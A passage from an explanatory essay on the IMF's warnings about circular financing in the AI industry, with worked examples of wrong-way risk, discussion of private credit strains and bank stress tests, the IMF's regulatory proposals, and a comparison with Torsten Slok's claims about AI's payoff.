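The recipients' equity and debt total about $620 billion. If they spent all of it on the $1.4 trillion of purchases they have promised, they would still need about $780 billion more from customers or new investors. The $1.4 trillion is nearly eleven years of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue at their latest annualized rates, though this comparison won't hold for long because Anthropic in particular has been growing so fast.

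A simplified example shows what happens when a customer fails. A chipmaker pays $10 billion for a stake in an AI developer. The developer borrows another $20 billion from lenders and promises to buy $10 billion of chips a year for four years. The chips cost the chipmaker $4 billion a year to make.

In the first year, the chipmaker invests $10 billion in its customer and gets the money back as payment for chips, so it has in effect swapped the chips for shares. It reports $6 billion of profit on the chips, before overheads and tax, but has $4 billion less cash than when it started.

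Suppose the developer can't find enough paying users and goes bankrupt after a year, leaving its shares worthless. The table compares this with the failure of an ordinary customer that had placed the same order with its own money.

| Chipmaker's loss | Ordinary customer fails | Customer it invested in fails |
|---|---|---|
| Future sales | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Profit expected on those sales | $18 billion | $18 billion |
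| Value of its investment | none | $10 billion |
| Total lost profit and investment | $18 billion | $28 billion |

The developer's lenders also lose money, $12 billion if they recover 40 cents on the dollar. The chipmaker might sell its unsold chips to other developers, but only if they are still expanding, and they are likely to be in trouble for the same reason.

The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk", because the investment loses value exactly when the sales disappear. Jason Wu, an assistant director at the IMF, called it a "triple whammy", presumably meaning the sales, the shares and the debt.

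These deals can be sensible and honest. Carmakers also lend money to their customers, and a chipmaker may understand an AI developer's prospects better than a bank does. But the AI companies rely on a few very large customers that all depend on the same market, whereas a carmaker has millions of borrowers, and those who lose their jobs mostly do so for unrelated reasons. The deals also increase a supplier's returns when its customer succeeds, as Amazon's large gain on its stake in Anthropic shows.

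Circular deals also make it harder to tell how many people would pay for AI with money they earned elsewhere. The same problem affects Ramp's spending data, which Slok relied on. Kedrosky notes that venture capital backs 80% of the largest AI spenders but only 13% of median spenders. The largest spenders may therefore be paying for much of their AI use with investors' money rather than sales revenue.

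### Other warnings, and whether lenders have become choosier

The Bank of England had described much the same danger in its December 2025 *Financial Stability Report*. It cited industry estimates that AI infrastructure spending could exceed $5 trillion over five years, with about half the money coming from outside the companies, mostly as debt. It warned that a fall in asset prices could then cause losses on loans. The European Central Bank's November 2025 *Financial Stability Review* focused more on investors, including funds that might have to sell quickly if clients withdrew their money. The circular deals that the IMF counted create another risk, because trouble at one AI company could spread directly to its suppliers.

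If lenders shared these worries, they should have started refusing riskier borrowers or charging them more, but the evidence that they have is mixed. Hyperscalers have become large sellers of bonds, which would be unlikely if buyers were avoiding them. Bond markets have so far absorbed heavy borrowing by governments and companies without significant disruption, according to Hedgeweek's *IMF warns of AI correction and rising bond yields*.

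Private credit, meaning loans that investment funds make directly to companies, has looked less stable. In April 2026, The New Arab reported that Apollo, Blackstone, KKR, Ares and Blue Owl had all limited withdrawals from private credit funds as investors grew nervous. Funds limit withdrawals because they can't quickly sell their loans to repay investors. These worries were about private lending in general, and the IMF thought at the time that the effect on the wider financial system could be contained. But private credit also helps finance AI suppliers such as neoclouds, and a fund struggling to pay its own investors has less to lend them.

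A widening gap between the interest rates that neoclouds and hyperscalers pay would be a better sign of choosier lenders than the amount of borrowing, which doesn't show what the borrowing costs. The heavy fall in neocloud shares this autumn suggests that such a gap is likely, but shareholders take losses before lenders do and tend to panic sooner.

### How well the banks could cope

The companies at the core of the AI industry have been profitable so far, which makes their share prices easier to justify, according to JRJ's *IMF报告称，AI资产调整、主权债收益率急剧上升和网络威胁构成三大突出风险* (2026), a machine-generated summary of the IMF's report. Vamvakidis and Wu also mention "exceptional earnings growth" at the companies driving the boom. This is an important difference from many dot-com companies, which had little revenue and no profit. But circular deals are one reason to treat this difference with caution, since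 some of the AI companies' earnings come from customers they helped to finance.

The IMF also does not think any of its three risks necessarily threatens financial stability by itself. Geng and Liu (2026) explain in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* ("IMF calls for action against three financial stability risks") that the danger comes when weaknesses elsewhere in the system amplify a shock until banks and other lenders stop doing their job.

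The IMF ran a stress test that combined an AI-led correction with higher energy prices, inflation and bond yields. Banks as a whole stayed resilient, but those with 22% of global banking assets ended up with too little capital to meet regulatory limits, up from 18% a year earlier. The increase can't be attributed to AI alone, because the test included several shocks and the previous year's scenario may have been milder. World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026) is hostile to the IMF, but it reasonably objects to calling more than a fifth of the banking system "pockets of weakness".

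Banks also carry some AI risk indirectly, by lending to the funds that lend to AI companies. The World Socialist Web Site, citing IMF figures, reports that US loans to hedge funds, credit funds and other nonbank lenders rose by 18% this year, and exposures to private equity and private credit by 30%. The IMF does not think these exposures are a systemic risk on their own. A bank that lends to a fund usually has a cushion against losses. For example, if a fund holds $10 billion of loans and has borrowed $3 billion from a bank, the loans must lose 70% of their value before the bank loses anything.

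The cushion helps less with a sudden need for cash. Direct-lending funds have promised to lend some borrowers money on demand. In a crisis, many of those borrowers would ask for it at once, just when the funds were short of cash themselves. Vamvakidis and Wu warn that credit could then become harder to get for the companies that need it most. A supermarket supplier that has never paid for AI could lose its loan because its lender had also backed data centers.

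### What the IMF wants governments to do

The IMF's advice on AI is mostly about debt. It wants regulators to limit borrowing in AI, private credit and other lending outside banks, and to limit the funding of slow-to-sell assets with money investors can withdraw quickly. Hedgeweek reports that the limits on borrowing would include borrowing through derivatives and margin loans.

One proposed tool is to make banks hold more capital against loans to these sectors. If a bank must hold $12 of its own money for every $100 it lends to AI companies, instead of $8, it can absorb a 12% loss before its depositors and other creditors are at risk. These loans also become less profitable, so the bank will probably make fewer of them. Another is to limit how much a bank can lend to one sector.

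These rules would protect banks, but some borrowers would go to private credit funds instead, which is presumably why the IMF wants limits on those funds as well. Tighter rules are also risky if they arrive during a downturn. A neocloud that needs to refinance its debts next year could fail because regulators had made its bank more cautious, even if it would otherwise have found enough customers.

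Geng and Liu report that the IMF also wants governments to focus on resilience, transparency and preparedness, because high debts leave them little room to rescue the economy after a shock. To make circular deals more transparent, each AI supplier could publish how much of its revenue comes from companies it has invested in or lent to. Investors could then see how much revenue comes from other customers.

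### Where the IMF and Slok agree and differ

The IMF and Slok both doubt that AI will soon earn enough to justify what companies spend on it. IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026) reports the IMF's concern about investment, borrowing and profit expectations running ahead of actual productivity gains. In July, Slok argued that a late payoff would force hyperscalers to borrow more and could end in a recession, a sequence close to the one the IMF describes.

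Slok and the IMF are making claims about different companies and different times. In his October note, Slok says that AI's customers in the S&P 493 have not profited from it so far. The IMF warns that AI investment and the profits of AI companies could weaken. It accepts that those companies have been making money, and so does Slok, whose charts show their margins rising. The IMF's warning can't confirm his "zero" because it concerns what might happen to Nvidia or a neocloud, and doesn't measure what AI has done for a bank or a supermarket.

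Either could also be right without the other. Slok's claim doesn't depend on debt, so if AI had done nothing for the S&P 493 but AI suppliers had paid for their data centers with spare cash, shareholders would lose money and the banks would be fine. The correction the IMF warns about could start with a jump in bond yields even while AI's customers were doing well.

The IMF and Slok also have different reasons to speak up. The IMF's job is to warn about dangers that may never arrive, so its warnings should be expected to be false alarms fairly often. Slok works for a large private lender, and the IMF wants tighter limits on borrowing in that sector.

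Better results at the S&P 493 would counter Slok's claim but would not necessarily resolve the IMF's concern. If hospitals and banks raised their margins by using small, cheap models that need few new data centers, the $1.4 trillion of promised purchases could still go unpaid.
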